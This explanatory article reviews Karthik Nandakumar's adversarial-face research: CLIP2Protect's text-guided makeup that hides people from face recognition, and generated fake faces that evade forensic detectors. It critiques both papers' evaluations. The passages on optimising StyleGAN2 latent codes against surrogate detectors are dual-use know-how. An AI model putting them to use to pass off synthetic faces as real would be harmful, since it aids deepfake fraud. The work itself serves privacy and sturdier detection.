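# Karthik Nandakumar's work on adversarial faces: CLIP2Protect and the evasion of fake-face detectors

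## Face recognition, fake-face detection and the tools used against both

Karthik Nandakumar is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning and on biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits. In 2023, while he was at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, he and his colleagues published two papers at the computer vision conference CVPR that use largely the same techniques. In *CLIP2Protect*, Fahad Shamshad, Muzammal Naseer and Nandakumar add generated makeup to a person's photo so that face recognition software fails to identify the person but people still can. In *Evading Forensic Classifiers with Attribute-Conditioned Adversarial Faces*, Shamshad, Srivatsan and Nandakumar generate faces of people who do not exist, with a chosen hair colour, age or ethnicity, that fake-face detectors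 classify as real. The researchers intend the makeup to protect people from face recognition, and they present the fake faces as a warning, in the hope that others will build sturdier detectors.

### Nandakumar's route to the subject

Nandakumar received his doctorate from Michigan State University in 2008. His thesis, supervised by Anil K. Jain, was on combining several biometrics, such as face, fingerprint and iris, in a single, more secure system, according to MBZUAI's *Aligning research and student careers* (2022), an article based on an interview with him. He then worked in Singapore, spending six years at the Institute for Infocomm Research, part of the country's research agency A*STAR, and another six at IBM Research, before joining MBZUAI in late 2020. He is now back at Michigan State as an associate professor and keeps an affiliation with MBZUAI, according to his Michigan State staff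 page, *Karthik Nandakumar*.

Two of Nandakumar's remarks in the 2022 interview bear directly on the papers of the following year. He said that deep learning algorithms can be accurate and still be "not completely secure", and that biometric systems are easy to fool, citing the old film trick of a latex coating over a fingertip. He also said that whoever gets hold of a person's biometric data "can track you everywhere, across different applications". After a leak, a person can't, for practical purposes, change their face the way they would change a password.

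*Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) gives some idea of what such tracking could look like. It reports on a prototype from the face search company Clearview AI that could follow a match with automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates.

### How a recognition system decides

A face recognition system first finds the face in a picture, then shifts, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns the cropped face into a list of numbers called an embedding (or template). In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, the network turns a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. No single number represents the nose or the chin. Training teaches the network to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of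 different people, and the network learns whatever features help it do that.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, e₁ and e₂:

cos(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the value exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more genuine ones.

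With good photographs, face recognition algorithms can now keep false matches very rare while missing few genuine pairs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for four commercial algorithms at false match rates from one in a thousand down to one in a million. Even at the strictest setting, each algorithm missed no more than about 1% of genuine pairs. However, the images were passport-style photographs of consenting volunteers, and accuracy falls when image quality is poor.

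Systems use these scores in two ways. In verification, the system compares a new image with one stored image and checks the score against the threshold, as at a passport gate. In identification, it compares the new image with a gallery of stored faces and looks for the best match. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on the privacy of similarity scores, distinguishes closed-set search, where the person is known to be in the gallery, from open-set search, which can also end in "no match". Identification needs a stricter threshold for the same level of security because each search makes many comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, a passport gate hardly ever confuses two people, but a search through a million strangers turns up one false match on average.

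An attacker may want a face recognition system to make one of two errors: failing to match a person's image to their other photos (dodging), or matching it to a particular other person (impersonation). Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call dodging "obfuscation" and class both as fraud, which is natural for a bank or a border agency. In *CLIP2Protect*, the "attacker" is the owner of the photo, and the adversary is whoever runs the recognition system.

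The two errors can occur separately. In verification, an altered photo may score above the threshold against both a stranger and its owner, in which case it impersonates without dodging. That is a poor result for someone who wants to avoid being found. The protection success rate is the share of protected images that the recognition system gets wrong in the intended way, so a high rate for impersonation is by itself weak evidence of dodging.

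### What a forensic classifier does

A forensic classifier, or fake-face detector, labels a face image as real or synthetic without identifying the person. To build one, a developer trains an ordinary image classifier on labeled examples of real photographs and generated images.

Many of the fakes come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Shamshad and colleagues distinguish the discriminator from a forensic classifier. By the end of training, the generator has learned to fool its own discriminator, whereas developers train a forensic classifier after the generator is finished and can use images from several unrelated generators.

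Such classifiers can also detect images from generators that were not used in their training. Wang and colleagues trained a well-known one on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from an older generator called Progressive GAN. It detects images from nearly a dozen generators with high accuracy, presumably because the generators leave some of the same traces. Researchers measure an attack on such a classifier by its attack success rate, the share of generated faces that the classifier labels real.

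### Adversarial images and the trouble with noise

An adversarial image is an image that a model misclassifies but that looks normal to people. Kilany and Mahfouz define it more narrowly, as a deliberately altered version of an original. Here the term also covers images generated from scratch, because there is no original photograph of a person who does not exist.

The simplest case is the white box, where the attacker can see inside the model. A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the output towards the wrong answer. The attacker changes all the pixels a little in the useful direction, then repeats the process on the altered image. A limit on how much any pixel can change is meant to keep the alteration invisible.

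Noise attacks adjust each pixel separately, and nothing in the method favours changes that look like part of a face. The result is a fine, irregular grain that is fairly easy to see on a smooth cheek or forehead. In the noise attacks that Shamshad and colleagues used as a comparison, each pixel could change by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Ten viewers, asked to pick the most realistic face from sets of four, almost never chose one altered in this way. A low enough cap would hide the grain, but it would also weaken the attack.

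Real attackers usually face a black box, meaning that they can't see the model's parameters and may not even know its design. This is the case with a commercial recognition service, for example. The standard workaround is to optimise the image against a surrogate, a known model for the same task, in the hope that the image will also fool the unknown model. An attack that succeeds in this way is said to transfer. Transfer is possible because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn some of the same features, so they make some of the same mistakes.

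Transfer is far from guaranteed, because an image can exploit a quirk of the surrogate that no other model has. Attackers therefore often use several surrogates at once, so that the image has to exploit weaknesses they all share. Even then, Shamshad and colleagues note, the images tend to overfit to those surrogates. Both 2023 papers measure transfer by holding back one research model and optimising against the others. This is a fair but somewhat lenient approximation of a black box, since the researchers chose all the models themselves.

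### StyleGAN2, a face with 18 sets of dials

Both papers avoid the grain by working with a face generator, StyleGAN2. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), at the chip company NVIDIA, introduced its predecessor, StyleGAN, in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In an ordinary GAN, a latent code (a list of random numbers) enters at the first layer and the network turns it into a picture. In StyleGAN, a small mapping network first converts 512 random numbers into another 512, which form a better organised code. That code then goes separately to each of the 18 layers that build the image, two for every resolution from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

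Since each layer receives its own copy, one can feed different codes to different layers. Karras, Laine and Aila took some layers' codes from one face and the rest from another, and looked at which features came along:

| Layers | Resolution | What they mainly control |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | pose, face shape, general hairstyle, eyeglasses |
| 5–8 | 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | smaller facial features, hairstyle, eyes open or closed |
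| 9–18 | 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 | colour scheme and fine texture |

This division between layers comes partly from training. For a share of the training images, the researchers switched from one random code to another at a random layer, which kept the network from relying on neighbouring layers always sharing a code. The boundaries are still approximate. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025), a later privacy method that Nandakumar co-wrote, places the features most tied to identity in the fourth to eighth layers and finer details in the last ten. Makeup is mostly colour and texture on the skin, so the late layers control it. A privacy tool needs to change a face's makeup while leaving its shape more or less alone, and editing the late layers makes this possible.

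Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented the second version of StyleGAN in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They removed flaws that resembled water droplets and trained the generator so that a step of a given size in the latent code changes the image by a roughly constant amount. This smoothness also makes it easier to find a code that reproduces a given picture, a procedure called inversion. Editing a real person's photo with the generator requires inversion.

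The NVIDIA researchers measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that a standard image classifier extracts from them. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. On a collection of 70,000 face photographs, FID fell from 4.40 for the original StyleGAN to 2.84 for StyleGAN2. The researchers pointed out that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, and that two generators with the same FID can produce pictures of visibly different quality.

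### CLIP, or how a sentence can steer a picture

The 18 sets of numbers have no labels, so an attacker who wants red lipstick needs a way to measure how closely an image matches the words "red lipstick". CLIP provides this measure. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One part of CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length.

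CLIP is trained to match images with their texts. A batch of N images and their N texts gives N × N possible pairs, of which only N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion pairs per batch. Images and texts end up in a single space, where a photo of a smiling woman lies near the words "a smiling woman". Cosine similarity, which face recognition systems use to compare two faces, can therefore also compare a face with a phrase.

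### Searching the latent code

Photo protection also began with noise. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), a paper on protecting photos by editing the facial expression, first reviews methods that add noise, then those that hide the alteration in makeup or search a generator's latent space. Shamshad, Nandakumar and their colleagues credit Li and colleagues with first using such a search against fake-face detectors, and present their own contribution as control over what the face looks like.

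The search starts from a latent code and the face that StyleGAN2 makes from it. A surrogate model scores how close this face comes to fooling it, and CLIP scores how well the face fits the text. Every part of the chain is differentiable, so the researchers can trace both scores back through the generator and calculate how to adjust the code. They make a small adjustment, generate the face again and repeat. The starting code can be random for a fake face, but it has to come from inversion for a real person's photo.

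Changing the latent code differs from adding pixel noise partly because there are fewer values to adjust. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has more than three million, while the latent code has 9,216, or 512 for each of 18 layers. More importantly, the code passes through a network that has learned to draw faces. Changing one pixel value can be meaningless, but changing the code tends to produce something that faces have, such as a darker lip, a different skin tone or a shadow under the eye. This does not always work, because codes far from the ordinary range yield distorted faces, so both papers penalise codes that stray too far from the starting point. Within that range, the alteration can be much larger than any noise attack would allow. Lipstick, for example, may shift thousands of pixels by far more than 15 brightness steps and still look like lipstick to a viewer.

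## CLIP2Protect: hiding a face from recognition systems with generated makeup

People who post a photo online want their friends to recognise them in it, but they can't control who else downloads it. A company or government agency can collect photos from social media and run them through a face recognition system that the people in the photos know nothing about. *CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) alters the photo before its owner posts it. The result should look natural and still look like the owner, yet fool the unknown system. In their conference slides, Shamshad and colleagues add that the tool should be easy to use and work for both dodging and impersonation.

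They write the task as an optimisation problem. Call the original photo x, the protected photo p and a photo of some other person, the target, t. D is the distance between two faces as the recognition system measures it. The protected photo should minimise

D(p, t) − D(p, x)

while H(p, x), a measure of how unnatural the change looks, stays under a limit. The expression falls when the protected photo moves towards the target, and also when it moves away from its owner. The trouble is that nobody can calculate either D or H. D belongs to a system that the user can't see, and there is no agreed formula for what looks unnatural to people. Much of the method consists of finding substitutes for them.

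### Noise, eye shadow and borrowed makeup

Shamshad and colleagues compare their method mainly with three earlier ones. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe the oldest, TIP-IM, in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* as a mask of noise laid over the face. Each pixel can change by up to 12 of 255 brightness steps, and a term in the optimisation rewards images that are statistically similar to real photos. Yang and colleagues show that giving this term more weight makes the pictures look better but makes the protection fail more often. Shamshad and colleagues object that the noise remains visible.

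Makeup hides adversarial changes better, because people expect it to alter a face. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed *Adv-Makeup* as an attack that a person could also wear in front of a camera. It adds only eye shadow, and this small area leaves little room for changes that fool an unknown model.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced AMT-GAN in *Protecting Facial Privacy*. It copies makeup from a reference photo onto the whole face. Such a network is trained partly by removing the makeup it has just applied and comparing the result with the original photo. Adversarial changes interfere with the removal, so Hu and colleagues added a module that filters them out first. Shamshad and colleagues still find unnatural marks in the pictures. They also object that the user has to supply a reference photo and that each new target requires retraining the network from scratch. Hu and colleagues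 report that AMT-GAN works better on pictures of women because its training data are unbalanced.

The remaining objection is that Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN are designed for impersonation, whereas a person seeking privacy mainly needs dodging, which keeps photos scraped from different sites from matching one another. In *MASQUE*, Kwon and Zhang (2025) later made a similar complaint about makeup methods in general.

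### Stage one: reproducing the photo

The method starts with inversion, the search for a latent code that reproduces the photo. A ready-made network called e4e estimates the code. StyleGAN2 then generates a face from the code, which resembles the person in the photo, but often not closely enough. In one example from Shamshad and colleagues, the commercial recognition service Face++ gave the reconstruction a similarity score of only 62.38 out of 100.

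Any makeup would then go on a slightly different person. To avoid this, the researchers keep the code fixed and adjust the generator. Over 450 steps, they change its weights to minimise

L_LPIPS(x, G(w₀)) + 0.5 · L₂(x, G(w₀))

where w₀ is the estimated code and G(w₀) is the face generated from it. L₂ compares the two images pixel by pixel. L_LPIPS compares them by features that a neural network extracts, which is closer to how people judge similarity. After this fine-tuning, the Face++ score in the example rises to 98.96.

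Each photo therefore needs its own copy of the generator. The approach relies on an earlier finding that small changes to the weights make the reconstruction almost perfect while keeping the generator useful for editing. It helps most with faces at unusual angles, which are common on social media and which inversion often reconstructs poorly.

### Stage two: three losses

The researchers now leave the generator alone and adjust the latent code for 50 steps. Each step aims to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities, or losses:

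L_total = L_adv + 0.5 · L_clip + 0.01 · L_latent

The adversarial loss, L_adv, is the expression from the problem statement, with surrogate models in place of the unknown system:

L_adv = D(G(w), t) − D(G(w), x), where D = 1 − cosine similarity

The two 1s cancel, so the loss equals the photo's similarity to its owner minus its similarity to the target. The loss starts near 1 because the reconstruction is almost identical to the original. If the search lowers the similarity to the owner to 0.30 and raises the similarity to the target to 0.35, the loss falls to −0.05. But at a threshold of 0.241, which the tests use for one of the models, the photo matches both people, so a low loss doesn't guarantee dodging.

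TIP-IM uses a loss of the same form, while AMT-GAN's adversarial loss only pulls the photo towards the target. Either loss requires a target face, and a real person might not welcome the false matches. Yang and colleagues suggest using consenting people or generated faces as targets, and TIP-IM also worked with generated faces.

The makeup prompt comes in through L_clip. The obvious approach would be to make the image as similar as possible to the words "red lipstick" in CLIP's space, but Shamshad and colleagues note that this changes the whole picture. They compare directions instead:

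L_clip = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

ΔT is the CLIP embedding of the makeup prompt minus that of the word "face". ΔI is the embedding of the edited image minus that of the original photo. The loss is zero when both differences point in the same direction, meaning the edit has changed the photo the way adding "red lipstick" changes the text. Whatever the two images share, such as the background, largely cancels out in ΔI.

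The latent loss limits how far the code can move from its starting point:

L_latent = ‖(w ⊙ m) − (w₀ ⊙ m)‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The mask m is 0 for the early layers of StyleGAN2 and 1 for layers 8 to 18, so the formula penalises changes in the later layers only. The early layers, which control pose and face shape, need no penalty because the search doesn't change them. It changes only the other 11 layers, which have 512 numbers each, or 5,632 of the 9,216 in the full code. Layer 8, one of these, is among the layers that *FaceAnonyMixer* ties most closely to identity.

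L_clip and L_latent together replace H, the measure of unnaturalness that nobody can calculate. When Shamshad and colleagues tested the method without them, the adversarial changes could appear as blemishes if the makeup prompt was dropped, and letting the search use every layer raised the protection success rate but turned the face into someone else's. They offer only sample pictures as evidence that people still recognise the owner, and did not test this with viewers.

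### Fooling a model that the search has not seen

The tests use four research models: IRSE50, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace. The researchers hold out each model in turn, use the other three as surrogates, and average the results over five makeup prompts.

This design and the verification thresholds come from Yin and colleagues. The thresholds correspond to a false match rate of one in a hundred, ten times the rate at the loosest setting in Edakoth and colleagues' tests. Such loose thresholds make impersonation easier and dodging harder. Even unaltered photos matched the targets 4.6% of the time.

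To test impersonation in face verification, Shamshad and colleagues protected 1,000 photos from CelebA-HQ and 332 from LADN, a makeup dataset, using four target people. They optimised with one photo of each target and tested with another. CLIP2Protect's protection success rate averaged 64.9%, compared with 52.8% for AMT-GAN, 50.1% for TIP-IM and 14.7% for Adv-Makeup. Reconstructed photos without adversarial changes reached 5.7%, so the gain comes almost entirely from stage two.

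The rate varies widely around the average, from 91.6% against IRSE50 on LADN to 41.7% against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. TIP-IM clearly beats CLIP2Protect in one of the eight comparisons, by 63.5% to 47.9% against FaceNet on LADN. Users don't know which of these models a real system most resembles, so they can't tell what rate to expect.

The figures for the rival methods are identical to those Hu and colleagues published a year earlier, which suggests that Shamshad and colleagues copied them and ran only their own method. This is reasonable because both teams used the same photos, targets and thresholds. It is less clear how TIP-IM was run. In its full form, TIP-IM chooses the most promising of ten targets at every step, and Yang and colleagues found that having several targets helps. Shamshad and colleagues say they used a single-target version for fairness. In their *Appendix For Paper* (2022),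 Hu and colleagues report running the official TIP-IM code with default settings except for one weight, but they don't give the number of targets.

A single target makes sense for impersonation, but it puts TIP-IM at a disadvantage for dodging, because people who want to hide don't much care whom the system mistakes them for.

### Dodging, and the top five matches

The dodging tests are closer to what a user needs, but they compare CLIP2Protect only with noise methods. Shamshad and colleagues left out AMT-GAN and Adv-Makeup, which were trained for impersonation. Each test uses 500 people with two photos each.

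For identification, the researchers put one photo of each person in the gallery and protect the other. Dodging succeeds at rank 1 if the best match is somebody else, and at rank 5 if the person in the photo isn't among the best five matches. The table combines results from the main paper and its *Supplementary Material*. LFW is a collection of lower-quality photos from the web.

| Average protection success rate | CLIP2Protect | TIP-IM |
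|---|---|---|
| Dodging, verification (CelebA-HQ and LFW) | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| Dodging, identification, rank 1 (LFW) | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| Dodging, identification, rank 5 (LFW) | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Dodging, identification, rank 1 (CelebA-HQ) | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Dodging, identification, rank 5 (CelebA-HQ) | 58.2% | 52.1% |
| Impersonation, identification, rank 1 (LFW) | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| Impersonation, identification, rank 5 (LFW) | 51.1% | 41.9% |

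On both collections, about four in ten users still appear among the top five matches. When they do, a person looking through the results, such as an investigator, has a good chance of picking the right face, because the protected photo is supposed to look like its owner.

The gallery also made hiding easier for the user in one respect, because it held only one photo of each person. Yang and colleagues used several photos of each person, reasoning that a gallery built from social media would contain several and that hiding from all of them at once is harder.

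CLIP2Protect beats TIP-IM on every average, though usually by less than ten percentage points. Shamshad and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" recent methods in identification, which slightly overstates the results. Against FaceNet on LFW, the older noise method TI-DIM does better at rank-5 dodging (52.0% to 51.2%), and TIP-IM does better at rank-5 impersonation (56.8% to 54.0%).

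FaceNet's results also depend heavily on how success is measured. On CelebA-HQ, dodging it has a 93.5% success rate in verification, the highest for any model, but in identification the rate is only 58.5% at rank 1 and 31.7% at rank 5, the lowest for any model. This is probably because FaceNet's threshold, 0.409, is the highest of the four, so a protected photo can score below it and still be more similar to its owner than to anyone else in the gallery. Some of the pairs might also have failed to match without protection, but Shamshad and colleagues give no dodging results for unaltered photos.

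### Commercial services

The researchers also tested impersonation on two commercial services, Face++ and Tencent's, using 100 photos from a collection. On Face++, CLIP2Protect's average confidence score for a match between the protected photo and the target was about 67 out of 100 for CelebA-HQ and 74 for LADN, compared with about 61 and 67 for the rival method AMT-GAN. Scores were lower on Tencent's service, where CLIP2Protect again beat its rivals but averaged no more than 45.6.

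Shamshad and colleagues take these scores as a sign of a high protection success rate, but an average doesn't show how many photos passed the threshold a customer of the service would set. The researchers also didn't measure how similar each photo remained to its owner, so these tests don't assess dodging. They do show that the method has some effect on systems whose design and training data the researchers didn't know.

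### Trading natural looks for privacy

CLIP2Protect has an FID score of 26.6, compared with 34.4 for AMT-GAN and 38.7 for TIP-IM, where lower scores mean more realistic images. Adv-Makeup does far better, at 4.2, because it changes only the area around the eyes. The scores for the other methods again match those reported by Hu and colleagues. FID depends on the choice of images and software, so small differences between the two papers would mean little.

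TIP-IM scores better than CLIP2Protect on measures that compare each protected photo directly with its original. Its PSNR, where higher means closer to the original, is 33.2 decibels, compared with 19.3 for CLIP2Protect. These figures correspond to typical brightness errors of about 6 steps out of 255 for TIP-IM and 28 for CLIP2Protect. Part of CLIP2Protect's error comes from imperfect reconstruction in stage one. But makeup is meant to be visible, so a pixel comparison penalises it even when it looks good. Hu and colleagues concluded that none of the usual measures, including FID, is suitable for makeup.

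The weight of the latent loss controls the balance between natural looks and protection. Shamshad and colleagues tried seven values:

| Weight of L_latent | FID (lower is better) | Protection success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 39.0% |
| 0.05 | 25.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.01 (used in the tests) | 27.8 | 76.2% |
| 0.005 | 30.1 | 83.8% |
| 0.0001 | 38.4 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 93.6% |

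Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly doubles the success rate but worsens FID by 6.4 points. Removing the penalty raises the success rate by another 17.4 percentage points but worsens FID by 15.4 points, to a worse score than TIP-IM's. The chosen value is therefore a sensible compromise.

The choice of makeup matters much less. Across 1,000 CelebA-HQ photos, the success rates for five prompts were 74.1% for "tanned", 77.3% for "pale", 78.4% for "pink eyeshadows", 78.7% for "red lipstick" and 79.2% for "matte". The paper gives their standard deviation as 1.24, but it should be about 1.8, or 2.0 if one treats the five as a sample from a larger set of prompts. The conclusion still holds, since the best and worst prompts are only about five percentage points apart. But these five are fairly ordinary choices from the 40 prompts the researchers had collected, which included "clown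 makeup" and "no makeup".

### Seventy seconds per photo

The main limitation Shamshad and colleagues acknowledge is the amount of computation. Protecting one photo of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes about 70 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that few people have at home. Stage one takes about 50 seconds and stage two about 20. At that rate, 100 photos would take nearly two hours.

AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photo, but it needs about 13 hours of retraining for each new target, so CLIP2Protect is faster for anyone who protects fewer than about 680 photos with the same target. AMT-GAN would be faster for a social network that wanted to protect its users' photos in bulk.

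The researchers planned to replace the slow fine-tuning in stage one with a network that predicts the necessary changes to the generator in a single pass, though stage two would still take 20 seconds. They also want software to choose a suitable prompt and target for each face, which the user now has to do. Text can be too limiting for users who want complex makeup styles, so the team's follow-up, *Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection* (2024), returns to reference photos. The three researchers have also applied for a US patent on the text-guided method, titled *System and method of protecting facial privacy using text-guided makeup* (2025).

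## How well CLIP2Protect's protection holds up

CLIP2Protect's headline protection success rate, an average of 64.9%, is for impersonation, which counts a photo as protected if it matches the target, even if it still matches its owner. For example, a hypothetical photo that scores 0.30 with the target and 0.35 with its owner would count as a success at IRSE50's threshold of 0.241, although it matches its owner more closely.

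Low thresholds make it easy for a photo to match both the owner and the target. Suppose the owner's and target's embeddings are at right angles, as those of two strangers roughly are. If the search turns the photo's embedding directly from the owner's towards the target's, the photo starts to match the target after about 14 degrees and stops matching the owner after about 76, so it matches both in between.

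In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for noise attacks. They optimised photos to impersonate someone, using MobileFace as the only surrogate. The photos dodged MobileFace 99.2% of the time. Against IR152 and FaceNet, which were not used in the optimisation, impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average, but dodging succeeded only 2.2% of the time against IR152 and 18.2% against FaceNet. Adding a term that pushes the photo away from its owner raised the dodging rates to 3.9% and 26.5%. A more elaborate method they designed for the purpose reached 5.4% and 32.5%.

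They left makeup methods out of the comparison. CLIP2Protect should do better than these attacks because its loss already contains both terms and it uses three surrogates. Its rate in separate dodging tests was much higher, averaging 80.4% in verification.

### Alignment and borrowed thresholds

There is also a problem with how researchers run these tests. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how thirteen face-protection methods, including CLIP2Protect, prepare images for the recognition models. In most cases, they did this by reading the released evaluation code.

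A deployed system aligns a face using five landmarks before recognizing it. CLIP2Protect's code also runs a detector, but it discards the landmarks and only crops the image to the box around the face and resizes it. A tilted head therefore stays tilted, and the eyes can end up in a different place in each photo.

Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and a fine pattern that survives one way of blending can cancel out in another. Parlayıcı and colleagues protected photos with a standard noise attack and fed the same files to the recognition models in two ways. When they shrank the whole photo, as many of the thirteen methods do, 54.8% of the photos evaded recognition. With proper alignment, 24.4% did. They then tried 99 photos on the commercial service Face++, where the attack succeeded 13.1% of the time. In the laboratory, the same attack had succeeded 13% of the time with alignment and 72%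 without it.

Makeup is coarser than noise and seems to survive resizing better. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two makeup methods, AMT-GAN and *DiffAM* (2024). DiffAM uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. With suitable thresholds, alignment lowered AMT-GAN's impersonation rate by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and DiffAM's rate rose. The researchers therefore found no separate loss from alignment for impersonation. They didn't re-run CLIP2Protect or measure dodging for any makeup method, so the effect of alignment on CLIP2Protect's dodging rate remains unknown.

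The thresholds are another reason to doubt the headline figure. To allow one false match in a hundred, a developer compares many pairs of photos of different people and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the pairs exceed. That threshold depends on how the system crops the photos. Whole photos of strangers share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold has to be higher. For IRSE50, Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.271 for aligned faces and 0.311 for whole photos.

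CLIP2Protect uses a threshold of 0.241, one of four it took from Adv-Makeup. Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four, and none of the papers explains where they came from. The thresholds work fairly well on aligned faces, with false match rates of 0.8% to 2.0%, but on whole photos the rates are 2.3% to 5.4%.

Box crops like CLIP2Protect's may be worse still. In a test with three newer recognition models, thresholds calculated for aligned faces gave false match rates of 2.6% to 8.9% on box crops. CLIP2Protect's own results are consistent with this, since 4.6% of unaltered photos matched the targets at a supposed false match rate of 1%. But its tests used only four target people, so a few chance resemblances could also explain the higher rate.

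Correcting the thresholds lowers impersonation rates. At 0.311, for example, the invented photo no longer matches the target, though it still matches its owner. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds for their own runs, AMT-GAN's impersonation rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. CLIP2Protect's rate would probably fall too, but halving it would not give a reliable estimate, because DiffAM's uncorrected rate was already far below the 75.8% its developers had published, and most of that difference remains unexplained. For dodging, corrected thresholds would favour CLIP2Protect.

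Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that CLIP2Protect's code scores the cropped face but saves the uncropped picture, which is the one a user would post. This is a smaller problem because both images show the same makeup. But a real system would crop the saved picture itself, and the published rates don't measure protection on that crop.

The comparison with TIP-IM, CLIP2Protect's main rival at dodging, may need correcting as well. TIP-IM is the only one of the thirteen methods whose tests align the face, and its noise is designed for aligned faces. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' runs, TIP-IM's dodging rate was 17.8% on whole photos and 42.9% on aligned ones. If Shamshad and colleagues used their own box crop on TIP-IM's photos, the crop could account for some or all of CLIP2Protect's modest lead.

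### A tracker with a growing gallery

In the tests so far, the tracker's gallery never changes. But a determined tracker has good reason to keep the photos already found and use them in the next search. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned this strategy into a procedure called DynTracker in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*.

The tracker starts with one photo of the person in the gallery and searches a large collection of internet photos for others whose closest match is that person. It adds these photos to the gallery under that person's name and searches the rest again, stopping when a round finds nothing new. The first round is the same as the ordinary test with a fixed gallery.

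Fan and colleagues tested ten protection methods, including CLIP2Protect. In one test that started from a single unprotected photo, the MagFace model identified 33.8% of the photos protected by CLIP2Protect when using the fixed gallery and 98.0% when using the growing gallery.

The researchers repeated the test on four datasets with four recognition models, averaging over five people per dataset. The table shows the lowest and highest share of protected photos that the tracker identified when it again started from an unprotected photo. The last column is for DivTrackee, their own protection method.

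| Dataset | CLIP2Protect, fixed gallery | CLIP2Protect, growing gallery | DivTrackee, growing gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2.5–33.8% | 83.3–98.0% | 26.6–31.9% |
| PubFig | 3.5–42.6% | 81.9–93.7% | 28.6–37.1% |
| UMDFaces | 3.0–31.5% | 81.6–95.5% | 29.2–33.6% |
| CelebA-HQ | 16.3–22.6% | 86.6–94.6% | 45.8–52.4% |

Without any protection, a fixed gallery identified between 82% and 99% of the photos. So against a growing gallery, CLIP2Protect's makeup hardly helps.

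The likely reason is that CLIP2Protect moves all of a user's photos towards the same target, which makes them resemble one another. A tracker who has identified one protected photo can use it to identify most of the others. In the MagFace test, when the tracker started from a protected photo instead of an ordinary one, it identified 80.4% of the others even with the fixed gallery.

When Fan and colleagues gave each photo a different target, the growing gallery's success rate fell from 98.0% to 82.7%, or to 85.8% with a protected starting photo, so the shared target is only part of the problem. DivTrackee keeps CLIP2Protect's generator and text prompts, but steers each photo towards a random face and penalises any resemblance to the last ten protected photos. The tracker still finds between a quarter and a half of the user's photos, far fewer than with CLIP2Protect.

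Fan and colleagues print identical CLIP2Protect figures for a preliminary test on one person and for the FaceScrub average over five, so it is unclear how many people those figures cover. Also, if the tracker adds a stranger's photo to its growing gallery by mistake, the next round may bring in more photos of that stranger. Fan and colleagues report that such errors were negligible, but they could be more common in a search through millions of people.

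### Photos that outlast the model

A tracker can also keep a downloaded photo for years and search it again with better software. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, raises this problem. As Fan and colleagues summarise the argument, users and developers of recognition systems are in unequal positions because the user alters a photo once, before posting it, while the developer can release a new model afterwards. The photo therefore has to fool every later model as well as today's.

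The argument was aimed at tools such as Fawkes and LowKey, which alter the photos that a tracker will collect as references. The changes are meant to make the system learn a false representation of the person, so that it fails to recognise an ordinary photo. CLIP2Protect is designed for a tracker that already has an ordinary photo. It alters new photos to try to stop them from matching that one, so it doesn't depend on corrupting the tracker's references.

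That avoids one difficulty for CLIP2Protect, which is designed to work against an unaltered reference photo. But it doesn't help with later models. Nobody can recall the copies of a photo that others have downloaded, and one successful search five years later is enough to identify the person. Because CLIP2Protect's code is public, a developer could also make protected photos and train a model to recognise the people in them.

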